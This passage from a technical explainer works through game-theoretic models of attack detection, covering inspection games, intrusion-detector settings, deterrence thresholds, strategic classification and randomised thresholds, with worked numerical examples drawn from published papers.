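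The flags themselves bring the store no net gain, because on inputs 2 and 3 the losses prevented by catching attacks exactly equal the cost of false alarms. The store's loss of 235 is therefore what these attackers would take if they kept to the same inputs and the store flagged nobody (10 × 1 + 67.5 × 2 + 22.5 × 4). The whole improvement on the unfiltered loss of 400 comes from pushing attackers towards less rewarding inputs. A store that judged its filter by the net value of the attacks it caught would measure zero and might switch the filter off.

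### When a flag is worth different amounts to the two sides

So far D has stood for both the inspection value and the detection penalty. Dritsoula and colleagues rely on this equality to make the game almost zero-sum, but the two amounts can easily differ. A fraudster loses little from a ban if new accounts are cheap, though the ban may save the store a good deal. From here on, D means only the inspection value.

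The zero-sum equivalence doesn't actually need the two to be equal. It survives whenever the inspection value is the same multiple of the penalty on every input, as a little algebra shows. Let H(v) be the harm that attack v does if it passes, and let D and F vary with the input. The payoffs are

$$U_A = R(v) - F(v)\,\pi(v)$$

$$U_D = -H(v) + D(v)\,\pi(v) - \frac{1-p}{p}\,C\sum_{v'} P(v' \mid \text{benign})\,\pi(v').$$

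Suppose D(v) = kF(v) for every v. Add H(v) − kR(v) to the defender's payoff. This amount depends only on what the attacker sends, so it cannot change the defender's best choice. The first two terms become −k times the attacker's payoff, and dividing everything by k gives

$$-U_A - \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C}{k}\sum_{v'} P(v' \mid \text{benign})\,\pi(v').$$

That is the original game with a false-alarm cost of C/k, and adding the false-alarm term to the attacker's payoff makes it zero-sum as before. If the ratio differs between inputs, no single k works, so this argument fails, although each side's indifference condition still holds at each input.

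The more general condition can cover ordinary spam blocking, where an attacker loses R(v) + F when a message is flagged. If blocking the message saves the defender an amount proportional to that loss, the ratio is constant and the equivalence holds. Thresholds on attack gain also remain sufficient. If the filter flagged a more rewarding message less often than a less rewarding one, no spammer would send the less rewarding message, and the defender would have no reason to flag it. The detection probability is now (R(v) − t)/(R(v) + F), which still rises with the gain.

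### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the table changes one number in the app store example. The table assumes that an attack that gets through harms the store by as much as the attacker gains.

| Change | Cut-off | Detection probability of inputs 1, 2, 3 | Attackers on inputs 1, 2, 3 | Attacker's payoff | Store's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 10, 67.5, 22.5 | 1 | 235 |
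| False-alarm cost 2 | 0.333 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 55, 45 | 2 | 290 |
| Inspection value 2 | 0.333 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 55, 45 | 2 | 290 |
| Penalty 8 | 0.2 | 0, 0.125, 0.375 | 10, 67.5, 22.5 | 1 | 235 |
| Top gain 4.8 | 0.2 | 0, 0.25, 0.95 | 10, 67.5, 22.5 | 1 | 253 |
| False-alarm cost 6 | 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Top gain 8 | 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 100 | 4 | 490 |

Doubling the false-alarm cost or halving the inspection value doubles the cover. Input 3 can then hide 45 attackers, and input 2 has more than enough cover for the other 55. The store stops flagging input 2, and every attacker earns 2 instead of 1.

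Doubling the penalty halves the detection probabilities and leaves attackers no better or worse off. The store doesn't gain either, because it flags 67.5 honest submissions instead of 135 but also catches half as many attackers, and the two effects cancel. Only honest developers are better off. In the original model, where one number serves as both penalty and inspection value, doubling that number would cut the store's loss from 235 to 167.5, but all of that saving comes from the higher inspection value.

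When input 3's gain rises to 4.8, the same 22.5 attackers use it as before, because the store flags that input 95 per cent of the time, which removes the extra incentive. The loss rises only because each of those attacks now does more harm.

The attackers' payoff rises in steps as the false-alarm cost increases. They earn 0 until the cost reaches about 0.44, then 1 until about 1.11, then 2 until about 4.44, and 4 after that. Each step comes when the inputs that the store still flags gain enough cover for all the attackers, so flagging the least rewarding of those inputs is no longer worth the false alarms. The store stops flagging input 1 at the first step, input 2 at the second and input 3 at the third. Dritsoula and colleagues find the same pattern in their example with up to 100 hits on a target. They infer that attackers need only a rough estimate of the defender's false-alarm cost. That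 seems right for what attackers can earn, though the proportions in which they mix inputs still change within each step.

How well an attacker can hide also depends on how much honest behaviour varies. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) models an intruder who copies data out of a company network by one of two routes, quickly or slowly. The defender sets an alert level for each link, measured in standard deviations above that link's normal traffic. An alert stops the theft but costs money to investigate, and honest traffic sometimes triggers one. Caulfield solves for the mixed equilibrium over a limited list of thresholds and durations, then varies the parameters. When traffic on the outgoing links varies more, the intruder steals more and finishes sooner. The defender sets lower thresholds on the steadier links, where a given amount of extra traffic is easier to see.

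In the same model, increasing the amount of data available lengthens the theft from 40–50 rounds to 280–350 and changes almost nothing else. The intruder keeps the rate steady because the rate triggers alerts. In the app store, a larger gain required a more intrusive app, and the store could see that. Caulfield's intruder can steal more data without looking any different in a given round, so the defender has no reason to change its thresholds.

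### When the defender must randomise

The last two rows of the table have no randomising in them. With a false-alarm cost of 6, the cut-off is 0.6. Even if all 100 attackers use input 3, its malicious probability is only 0.526, so the store flags nothing and the attackers take the full 4 each. With v* for the most rewarding input, the general condition for never flagging is

$$\frac{C}{C+D} \;\ge\; \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,P(v^* \mid \text{benign})}.$$

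If several inputs share the highest gain, their benign shares add together. The condition can hold because attackers are rare, just as it can hold because false alarms are expensive. With its original costs, the app store should flag nothing if fewer than one submission in 41 comes from an attacker.

If flagging the top input does pay, the next thing to check is whether the attackers would leave. They stay when

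$$R(v^*) - F \;\ge\; R(v'),$$

where v' is the input with the next highest gain. With a top gain of 8 and a penalty of 4, an attacker who uses input 3 and always gets caught keeps 4, while input 2 offers only 2. All 100 attackers stay on input 3. The store measures a malicious probability of 0.526 there, flags the input every time, and next month measures 0.526 again. The standard cut-off is the best rule here, with no chase, and it reduces the loss from 800 to 490. Dritsoula and colleagues give click fraud as a case where this could happen. Website owners who fake clicks on the advertisements they carry can choose cheap keywords to avoid attention, or expensive ones that pay enough to make detection worthwhile. The experiment with the secret sensor lies exactly on the boundary, since its two best attacks earn 6.1 and 5.1 and the penalty is 1.

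If neither condition holds, no fixed rule is stable and the defender must randomise, though not necessarily on every input. With a top gain of 5.5, the store flags input 3 every time and input 2 one time in eight, so an attacker expects to gain 1.5 from either. Of the attackers, 67.5 use input 2 and the other 32.5 use input 3, whose malicious probability is 0.265, safely above the cut-off.

The fixed rule for determined attackers applies only if they keep the gain from an attack even when caught. A spammer gains nothing by persisting if the messages never arrive, so against spammers the defender must choose between flagging nothing and randomising.

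Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, found the same three outcomes in a simpler game. A firm can pay to check a user's activity logs, and a dishonest user can hack or behave. Hackers get a fixed satisfaction from breaking in (curiosity, prestige among peers) and keep it if caught. If a check would cost more than it recovers on average even when every dishonest user hacks, the firm never checks. If the satisfaction outweighs the expected penalty under constant checking, every dishonest user hacks, and the firm always checks provided checks pay for themselves. Otherwise both sides randomise, and the share of users who hack is the cost of a check divided by the average damage recovered by checking a hacker. This ratio is the standard cut-off for this game. A hacker's alternative is to behave and earn nothing, so the next highest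 gain in the condition above is zero.

### Why a higher penalty may not reduce attacks

These games are known as inspection games. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, defines one as a conflict in which an inspector verifies that another party follows legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them quickly and with high probability. The subject grew out of arms-control problems in the 1960s. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, and treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Dritsoula and colleagues describe a two-step method from this literature. The first step solves an auxiliary zero-sum game in which the violator chooses how to cheat and the inspector chooses a test with a given false-alarm rate. The second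 step uses that solution to solve the full game. Dritsoula and colleagues instead solve the full game in a single step.

The penalty row of the table shows no change in attackers' behaviour, which is a well-known and disputed feature of these games. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) distinguishes a driver deciding whether to speed, who faces police who respond to drivers, from someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who faces a problem in decision theory because the weather doesn't respond. Tsebelis calls treating the first problem like the second the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". In the mixed equilibrium, a higher fine leads the police to patrol less and leaves the amount of speeding unchanged, whereas drivers who took the patrols as fixed would speed less. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) obtains this result again in two richer models, one in which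 each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two strategies. It also discusses other models of police and public that reach different conclusions.

The result holds only while both sides are randomising, and a large enough change in the penalty can start or stop the randomising. In the app store example with a top gain of 8, a penalty of 5 leaves all 100 attackers using input 3, because they still net a gain of 3 when caught. At a penalty of 6.5, only 32.5 of them use it. Above 7, the number drops to 22.5 and stays there however severe the penalty becomes, so penalties deter the worst attacks in this example only up to a point.

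It also assumes that both sides have finished adjusting. If the penalty doubled overnight and the store went on flagging as before, attackers would move to input 1 at once and return only as the store flagged less often. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) revisits the paradox using evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread through a population. As its title indicates, it claims the paradox disappears when the numbers of inspectors and potential offenders are finite.

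### Configuring an intrusion detector

Most organisations can't examine every user, so they buy software that raises alarms and then investigate some of the alarms. The software's setting fixes a point on its ROC curve. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, model a firm that chooses this setting first. Users learn roughly what it is, and then the firm decides whom to investigate while users decide whether to hack.

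Without a detector, the firm investigates each user with a probability equal to the hacker's gain divided by the penalty. The share of users who hack equals the cost of an investigation divided by the damage it recovers. As in Loiseau's monitoring game, each side's payoffs determine the other's behaviour. In one of Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu's examples, the gain is 8, the penalty is 10, and an intrusion causes damage of 100. An investigation costs 2 and recovers half the damage. So the firm investigates 80 per cent of users, and 4 per cent of users hack.

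The example uses a poor detector, whose false-alarm rate is the square of its detection rate. The figures below show the model's results at several settings, excluding the firm's income from normal use.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Whom the firm investigates | Users who hack | Loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 80% of everyone | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | All alarms, 60% of the rest | 5.9% | 4.9 |
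| 0.8 | 0.64 | All alarms | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 89% of alarms | 3.6% | 3.6 |

A hacker's overall chance of being caught is 80 per cent in every row, because hacking just breaks even at that rate. At a detection rate of 0.5, investigating alarms alone cannot reach 80 per cent, so the firm must also investigate users who raised no alarm. This is worthwhile only if 4 per cent of those users are hackers. Since the detector has already removed half the hackers from that group, the overall hacking rate has to be higher than it would be without the detector, and the firm is worse off for having it.

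Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu separate two effects of a detector. It targets investigations better, which always helps the firm. It also changes how many users hack, which helps only if the detection rate is at least the hacker's gain divided by the penalty (0.8 here). Below that rate, the harm from extra hacking outweighs the benefit of better targeting. *The value of intrusion detection systems in information technology security architecture* (2005) also finds a critical detection rate set by the hacker's benefit and cost.

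The best setting is this critical rate, because a higher one adds false alarms that deterrence doesn't require. It doesn't depend on the firm's own costs, whereas the standard method uses those costs and the base rate but ignores the hacker's payoffs. Here, the standard method starts from the measured hacking rate of 4 per cent and picks the point where the ROC curve has slope 1. This gives the detection rate of 0.5 in the table, which is worse than having no detector. If the firm keeps measuring the new hacking rate and recalculating, the detection rate moves to 0.75, then to about 0.88, then down to 0.44, much like the app store's repeated adjustments.

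Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compare the two methods and find that firms usually lose less with the game-theoretic one, because the standard method often sets the detector too high or too low. The exception is when the two methods give sufficiently similar settings, in which case the standard method costs firms the same or less. *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004) extends the comparison to fraud in finance, tax and auditing with the same findings, and specifies that the exception applies when both sides move simultaneously.

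Both papers acknowledge that the game-theoretic method needs the attackers' gains and penalties, which are hard to estimate, while the standard method needs only the probability of attack, which firms can obtain more easily. But that probability may be of little use. In the example without a detector, the measured hacking rate of 4 per cent equals the cost of an investigation divided by the damage it recovers. If hackers gained 2 from a break-in instead of 8, the best detection rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, but the hacking rate would stay the same.

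## Attackers with limited control over what the defender sees

In Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu's model of intrusion detectors, users decide whether to hack but have no influence over whether the detector raises an alarm. The app store's attackers chose their input freely. Many real attackers have only partial control. A thief decides whether to use a stolen card but doesn't choose the cardholder's spending history or home address, and the bank compares the payment with both.

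If attackers can choose only whether to attack, the best rule is again a cut-off on the malicious probability, though usually not at the standard level. If they can also disguise themselves a little, the best rule can take odd forms.

### Why a likelihood-ratio threshold is enough

Suppose the features of an attack follow a fixed distribution P(x | attack), and those of honest inputs follow P(x | benign). A rule flags features x with probability φ(x), which allows for rules that flag at random. Its detection rate d and false-alarm rate f are

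$$d = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{attack})\,\varphi(x), \qquad f = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{benign})\,\varphi(x).$$

Potential attackers can't choose their features, so only the rule's detection rate, d, matters to them. It therefore determines how many of them attack, and the defender's loss depends only on d and the false-alarm rate, f. If fewer false alarms mean a smaller loss for any given d, then some threshold on the likelihood ratio is optimal.

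The proof is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in hypothesis testing. Take any rule φ with rates d and f. Build a second rule φ* that flags every input with a likelihood ratio above some level k and passes every input below it. At exactly k, it flags with whatever probability brings its detection rate to d. Then for every x,

$$\bigl[\varphi^*(x) - \varphi(x)\bigr]\,\bigl[P(x \mid \text{attack}) - k\,P(x \mid \text{benign})\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

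Above the threshold, φ* is 1, so neither bracket is negative. Below it, φ* is 0, so neither bracket is positive. The product of the brackets is therefore never negative, and adding it up over all x gives (d − d) − k(f* − f) ≥ 0, so f* ≤ f when k > 0. If k is zero, φ* flags only inputs that attackers can produce, and any other rule that catches every attack must flag those too, so again f* ≤ f. The two rules have the same detection rate, so they face the same number of attackers, and the threshold rule causes no more false alarms than the other rule.

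The argument doesn't depend on how attackers respond to d. They may have different gains and penalties, or miscalculate, as long as their features come from the same distribution. The argument doesn't apply if attackers can choose between two styles of attack with different features, because the two styles can have different detection rates.

If the base rate is fixed, this threshold is also a cut-off on the probability that an event is malicious. However, C/(C + D) is the right cut-off only if the number of attacks does not depend on what the defender does.

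### Deterrence in numbers

Suppose a defender faces 1,000 potential senders, of whom 900 are honest and 100 are potential attackers. The defender takes one reading x from each input. Honest readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack readings are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The likelihood ratio of attack to honest is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best rule flags every reading above some threshold.

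The potential attackers' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker who is caught loses the gain and incurs a penalty of 0.25, and one who decides not to attack sends nothing. The defender loses 10 for a missed attack, 1 for a false alarm, and nothing for a caught attack.

A defender who assumes that all 100 will attack sets the likelihood-ratio threshold at 9 × 1/10 = 0.9, which corresponds to a reading of 0.947. This catches 85.4 per cent of attacks and flags 17.2 per cent of honest inputs. But an attack with gain g pays only if

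$$(1-d)\,g > 0.25\,d, \quad\text{that is,}\quad g > \frac{0.25\,d}{1-d}.$$

At d = 0.8 the right-hand side is 1, the highest gain anyone has, so a detection rate of 80 per cent deters everyone. A higher detection rate only adds false alarms. The defender can raise the threshold to 1.158, which catches exactly 80 per cent and reduces the false-alarm rate to 12.3 per cent and the number of false alarms from 155 to 111.

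A detection rate of 80 per cent is best for the defender. At any lower rate d, the share of potential attackers who attack is 1 − 0.25d/(1 − d), and each succeeds with probability 1 − d, so the expected loss from attacks is 1,000 × (1 − 1.25d). Each extra percentage point of detection therefore reduces the loss by 12.5, and even just below 80 per cent it adds only about 6.6 false alarms, so the defender should raise detection to 80 per cent and no further. If everyone attacked, an input at the new threshold would have a 13.2 per cent probability of being malicious, compared with the standard cut-off of 1/11, or 9.1 per cent.

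Deterrence can also lower the threshold. If the loss from a missed attack is 2 instead of 10, the standard calculation gives a threshold of 1.752, but the best threshold is 1.640. Full deterrence is not worthwhile here, so some attacks continue. Each extra point of detection is worth 1.25 times what the standard calculation assumes, because it discourages some attackers and catches others.

The deterrence threshold depends on the attackers' payoffs, which the defender may misjudge. Suppose the penalty is really 0.2, moderately lower than the defender assumed. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the 20 potential attackers with gains above 0.8 now attack, and on average four get through. With the original loss of 10 per missed attack, the total loss rises from 111 to 151, which is still slightly below the 155 at the standard threshold.

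### Why the defender must commit

The deterrence threshold stops all attacks, so every input has zero probability of being malicious, and the 111 inputs the filter flags are all honest. A defender free to reconsider would see no benefit in the filter and turn it off, and the attackers would come back.

If neither side can commit, each ends up choosing its best response to the other. About 38 of the 100 potential attackers attack, and the defender's best threshold given that number is 1.436. The table compares this outcome with the two thresholds the defender could announce and keep.

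| Defender's rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attackers | Loss per 1,000 senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cut-off, assuming everyone attacks | 0.947 | 85.4% | 17.2% | 0 | 155 |
| Commitment to the best threshold | 1.158 | 80.0% | 12.3% | 0 | 111 |
| No commitment | 1.436 | 71.4% | 7.6% | 38 | 176 |

The defender who keeps updating the base rate does worst. Even a defender who always assumes that everyone attacks, when nobody does, loses less. Choosing randomly among thresholds wouldn't help a defender who can commit, because a single threshold already gives the fewest false alarms for any detection rate.

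A committed defender also can't retrain on fresh data in the usual way, because successful deterrence leaves no attacks to learn from. The defender has to estimate P(x | attack) from older or staged attacks.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about crime. People in several groups decide whether to offend, and an adjudicator who wants to minimise crime judges them on a noisy signal. Unlike in the example above, people who obey the law still risk a false accusation, so the incentive to obey it depends on d − f. That difference is largest when the adjudicator convicts whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. If the signal is equally informative in every group, the best threshold on the signal is therefore the same for all of them, however common crime is in each.

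The same threshold on the signal implies different cut-offs on the probability of guilt in groups with different base rates. If the threshold is at a likelihood ratio of 1, evidence at the threshold leaves the base rate unchanged, so the probability cut-off is 5 per cent in a group where 5 per cent offend and 20 per cent in a group where 20 per cent do. An adjudicator who wanted only to classify people accurately would use one probability cut-off for everyone. Jung and colleagues describe the crime-minimising rule as a commitment not to use group membership, even though membership is informative once people have decided whether to offend.

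### Attackers who set a rate

An attacker may also control how often to attack, while what the defender sees in each period is random. Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio (2012), in *A Network Security Classification Game*, study a defender who must tell a spy from a spammer. In each period, the attacker hits either a file server or a mail server. Spammers hit the file server by accident 10 per cent of the time. The spy wants the files but may sometimes hit the mail server to look like a spammer. The spy chooses a fixed probability θ of hitting the file server in each period.

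After N periods with z hits on the file server, the likelihood ratio of spy to spammer is

$$\left(\frac{\theta}{0.1}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-\theta}{0.9}\right)^{N-z}.$$

The likelihood ratio rises with z, so the likelihood-ratio test reduces to counting hits. For a given θ, the defender's best threshold on the ratio is the standard one. In one of the paper's scenarios, 1 per cent of attackers are spies, and mistaking a spammer for a spy brings a loss of 10. A spy whom the defender clears keeps attacking for ever, which brings a discounted loss of 100θ. If the defender expects θ = 0.375, the threshold is 99 × 10/37.5 = 26.4. The best observation period is 17 rounds, and the threshold then corresponds to six hits.

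A spy who behaved as expected would escape 34 per cent of the time, but the spy's best response is to lower θ to about 0.27, which raises the chance to 70 per cent. If the defender expects a rate that low, classification takes too long to be worthwhile, so the defender does best to clear everyone immediately. The spy then attacks the file server in every period. Bao and colleagues find that when the defender commits to a fixed number of observations, the spy often jumps between hiding and attacking at full rate like this, so there is often no equilibrium in fixed choices.

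The chase often ends if the defender can decide after each observation whether to continue. For any θ, the defender's best response is then Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The defender updates the malicious probability after every hit. They classify the attacker as a spy if the probability is above an upper cut-off, as a spammer if it is below a lower one, and otherwise keep watching.

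In the scenario above, the two sides settle at θ ≈ 0.244, and the defender clears a suspect below a probability of about 0.7 per cent and accuses one above about 77 per cent. Starting from a base rate of 1 per cent, the defender would accuse a suspect after seven file-server hits in a row, or clear one after two or three initial hits on the mail server. A defender who had to decide immediately would use the standard cut-off of 10/(10 + 24.4), or 29 per cent. Being able to wait for more evidence raises the cut-off for an accusation to 77 per cent.

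In the file-server game that Dritsoula and colleagues solved in 2012, the intruder chose an exact number of hits and the defender had to randomise. Here the spy's hits are random, which smooths the response to any test and often makes fixed cut-offs stable. Bao and colleagues showed this by numerical search and also found a case with no equilibrium with fixed cut-offs.

They defend the assumption of a constant rate by proving that, for a given expected number of file-server hits, independent hits at a constant rate are the hardest to distinguish from a spammer's, as measured by the average log-likelihood ratio. This justifies a constant rate only during the test. Afterwards, a spy would want to attack at full rate, which the model doesn't allow.

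### When more false alarms can help

The Neyman–Pearson argument assumed that, at a given detection rate, fewer false alarms are always better. Penn and Patty (2025) drop this assumption in *Classification in Equilibrium*. In their model, a designer commits to a rule, and each person then decides whether to comply with some standard, at a private cost that varies from person to person. The designer sees only a signal, and higher signals are relatively more likely to come from people who comply. Passing is worth r to everyone. As in the crime model, people who comply can still fail, so a person complies if the cost is at most r(d − f).

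The designer gives a value to each of the four combinations of behaviour and decision, and may face a cap on the share of people who pass. Penn and Patty prove that a single threshold on the signal is always optimal, though the best rule may pass the people below it instead of those above.

Their proof divides the signals into narrow bands and calculates how the designer's payoff changes if slightly more people in one band pass. Leaving aside the cap, this has a direct effect on people already in the band and an indirect effect on how many people comply. The sum has the form

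$$X \cdot P(\text{band} \mid \text{comply}) - Y \cdot P(\text{band} \mid \text{not comply}),$$

where X and Y are the same for every band. The ratio of the two probabilities rises with the signal, so the expression can change sign only once. The designer therefore passes everyone on one side of a cut, but the proof leaves open which side.

In one of their examples, the designer wants to classify as many people correctly as possible, and 16 per cent of people would comply without any incentive. Signals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for people who comply and 0 for people who don't. The best ordinary threshold, which passes signals above −0.26, raises compliance to 91 per cent and classifies 85 per cent of people correctly. The best inverted threshold, which passes only signals below −1.55, lowers compliance to 7 per cent but classifies 87 per cent of people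 correctly.

The inverted rule works by making the population more predictable. Complying reduces a person's chance of passing from about 6 per cent to less than 1 per cent, so most people who would have complied no longer do. The designer can then fail almost everyone and usually be right. Without manipulating incentives, the designer would be right 84 per cent of the time by failing everyone. An accuracy target can therefore reward a designer for making behaviour worse. With several groups, the same target may encourage compliance in one and discourage it in another.

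Penn and Patty also give conditions that rule this out. Whatever the decision, the designer must be at least as well off if the person complied as if they didn't. The designer also must not prefer both to fail people who complied and to pass people who didn't. Accuracy doesn't meet the first condition, because failing someone who didn't comply scores 1 and failing someone who did scores 0.

A security filter meets the conditions if a flagged attack still harms the defender at least as much as a false alarm does. An app store could meet this requirement, since a malicious app does damage before the store removes it. A spam filter probably doesn't, because a blocked message does no harm. When a filter fails the requirement, Penn and Patty can construct cases where an inverted filter is optimal, but that doesn't make one optimal in general. When most senders are honest, an ordinary threshold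 already makes the population more predictable by discouraging the few attackers, so an inverted one seems unlikely to help.

### Cheap imitation and rules with two cut points

Penn and Patty then let people cheat. Cheating costs each person a fixed fraction of what compliance would cost them. It improves their signal, but the designer still counts them as non-compliant. The best rule may now have two cut points, passing either only the signals between them or only those outside them.

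The proof again looks for places where the value of passing a band changes sign, but now three distributions contribute:

$$W(s) = X\,g_{\text{comply}}(s) + Y\,g_{\text{cheat}}(s) + Z\,g_{\text{neither}}(s).$$

If the three distributions belong to the same exponential family (for example, normal distributions with equal variance), dividing by the last one leaves a constant plus two exponential terms. The slope of such a curve changes sign at most once, so the curve crosses zero at most twice. With less regular distributions, the curve could cross zero more often, and the best rule could have more than two cut points.

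In the main example, cheating costs 40 per cent as much as compliance and is almost as convincing, with signals centred on 2 for compliance, 1.75 for cheating and 0 for neither. The designer again wants accuracy.

| | Pass signals above 1.11 | Pass all signals except those between −0.04 and 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing after compliance | 81% | 78% |
| Chance of passing after cheating | 74% | 72% |
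| Chance of passing after neither | 13% | 58% |
| People who comply | 65% | 63% |
| People who cheat | 35% | 21% |
| Correct decisions | 61.7% | 62.1% |

Under the single threshold, cheating raises a person's chance of passing from 13 to 74 per cent, so everyone who doesn't comply cheats. The second rule passes many people with very low signals, so cheating raises the chance only from 58 to 72 per cent. Many of those who don't comply therefore stop cheating, and their signals become easier to tell apart from those of people who comply.

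The two-cut rule improves accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Penn and Patty checked that it beats every single-threshold rule, but they call it "more accurate" rather than optimal because they couldn't prove that no other two-cut rule does better. In another example, a rule that passes only a middle band, between 0.85 and 1.08, raises accuracy from 87 to 88 per cent while causing 18 per cent of people to cheat.

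These examples show that a single threshold is not always best, but they are weak evidence that a security filter should have two, because both kinds of error count equally in them. The rule in the table discourages disguise by letting through a large share of the people who don't attempt it, which is a bad choice if each of them does serious harm.

### Thresholds when disguise has a price

Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, deals with people who can change their features at a cost after seeing the classifier. Their true label stays the same. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study what they call separable costs, where moving from features x to features y costs

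$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

In Hardt and colleagues' model, acceptance is worth 2, so people will bear a cost of up to 2 to get it. If s is the lowest value of c₂ among the features a classifier accepts, someone who starts at x will get in when s − c₁(x) is at most 2. Only s affects who gets in, so the designer can replace any classifier with a rule that accepts every y with c₂(y) ≥ s, and the same people will get in. The best rule is therefore a threshold on c₂, the cost of reaching a set of features, and Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a good one from labelled examples.

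The size of the adjustment is easiest to see with linear classifiers, which accept people whose weighted sum of features reaches a level b. In Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, acceptance is worth β, and one unit of feature i costs αᵢ and adds wᵢ to the sum. People spend their money on the feature that raises the sum most cheaply, so the most they can profitably add is

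$$S = \beta \max_i \frac{w_i}{\alpha_i}.$$

If the designer raises the threshold from b to b + S, everyone who originally reached b can reach the new level, and nobody else can. The classifier therefore makes the same errors as it would if nobody changed anything. The burden falls on qualified people near the boundary, who now have to raise their scores to be accepted.

This result assumes that honest people adjust their features as readily as everyone else. Senders of ordinary email mostly don't, so the defender wrongly flags more of them. In the earlier deterrence example, suppose every attacker could freely reduce the reading by up to 0.5. To keep detection at 80 per cent, the defender would have to lower the threshold from 1.158 to 0.658. The false-alarm rate would stay at 12.3 per cent if honest senders also reduced their readings by 0.5, but would rise to 25.5 per cent if they did nothing.

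Some changes are real improvements. For example, a loan applicant who reduces their debts may become more likely to repay. Shrivastava and colleagues show that, with a single feature, the best threshold in such cases lies between the original one and the fully shifted one, because some of the people who move up to the boundary now deserve to pass.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports an experiment on how much disguise can reduce a classifier's accuracy. On a balanced set of spam data, a classifier that ignored strategic behaviour was 81 per cent accurate before people changed their features and about 54 per cent accurate afterwards, where guessing would give 50. The algorithm from Hardt and colleagues anticipates manipulation but requires separable costs, and the true costs in this test were not separable. A method trained with the correct cost function restored accuracy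 to about 80 per cent in a large part of the experiment. The experiment assumes that the defender knows this function, which a real defender would have to find out.

### Declining to decide

A defender may be able to leave doubtful inputs undecided, for example by sending them to a person for review. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds this option to a fixed classifier. The defender incurs a penalty c for each abstention, and the people being classified benefit only if the classifier accepts them.

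The option to abstain can't hurt a defender who uses it optimally, since the defender can choose never to abstain. Alkarmi and colleagues also show that, if the classifier correctly ranks people by how likely they are to qualify, a defender who expects manipulation should abstain at least as much as one who doesn't.

In the paper's main example, people's true features are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those above zero are qualified. The classifier accepts anyone who shows at least zero. The manipulation cost rises with the square of the distance moved, and K is the furthest anyone will move. Without abstention, everyone between −K and 0 moves up to zero and gets in, so the error rate is K/4. If c, the loss from each abstention, is below 0.5 and K is below 2, the defender should abstain whenever the observed feature is within K of zero. Qualified people in that range can move up to K,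 where the classifier accepts them, but unqualified people would have to move further than K to get there. The defender's loss falls to cK/4. With K = 1 and c = 0.3, the loss drops from 0.25 to 0.075.

Most of this benefit comes from moving the level people have to reach. If the defender could raise the acceptance threshold from zero to K, as in the linear result above, the same people would get in and the loss would be zero. Abstention is useful in this example because Alkarmi and colleagues hold the classifier fixed. With noisy labels, no threshold could separate the two groups perfectly, so abstention might be useful even if the defender could move the threshold.

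Abstention can also increase manipulation when disguise is easy. With K = 3 and c below 0.5, the best abstention band runs from −2 to 2. The share of unqualified people who manipulate their features falls from all to half, but those who still do have to move all the way to 2. The total distance moved by unqualified people, divided by the size of the whole population, rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

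## Random thresholds and what the attacker can observe

Many defenders use a detector that someone else built and can adjust only its threshold. Since attackers tend to stay just below a fixed threshold, defenders may want to keep changing it at random. How much that helps depends on what attackers can learn about the threshold.

### A game on the ROC curve

Lisý and colleagues study a game in which the attacker and defender each choose a threshold for the same detector. In the password-guessing example, the threshold is a number of login attempts per second. The attacker picks a threshold τ and launches the strongest attack that a detector set at τ would let through. The attack passes if the defender's threshold is at least as high as the attacker's.

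An attacker earns r(τ) if an attack of strength τ passes, and r(τ) never decreases as τ increases. If the defender catches the attack, the attacker earns nothing and pays a penalty F. The attacker can also choose not to attack and earn zero.

Some attackers in the model ignore the detector and attack as they always have. The measured ROC curve describes how well each threshold catches them. Write f(τ) for the false-alarm rate, d(τ) for the detection rate, C for the false-alarm cost and M(τ) for the cost of missing an attack. Before any strategic attacks, a threshold of τ costs the defender

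$$b(\tau) = C f(\tau) + M(\tau)\,[1 - d(\tau)].$$

If there are A strategic attackers for every ordinary one, a strategic attack of strength τ that passes adds a further loss of A·M(τ). The standard method leaves out this second loss and uses the threshold with the lowest b.

Now suppose the defender draws the threshold at random, and let G(τ) be the probability that the draw is below τ. An attack of strength τ then earns (1 − G(τ))r(τ) − G(τ)F on average. To stop any attack from earning more than t, the defender needs

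$$G(\tau) \ge \frac{r(\tau) - t}{r(\tau) + F}.$$

The right-hand side is the detection probability found earlier for spam blocking, where attackers also lose their gain when caught. The defender must detect stronger attacks with higher probability, and does so by sometimes using low thresholds.

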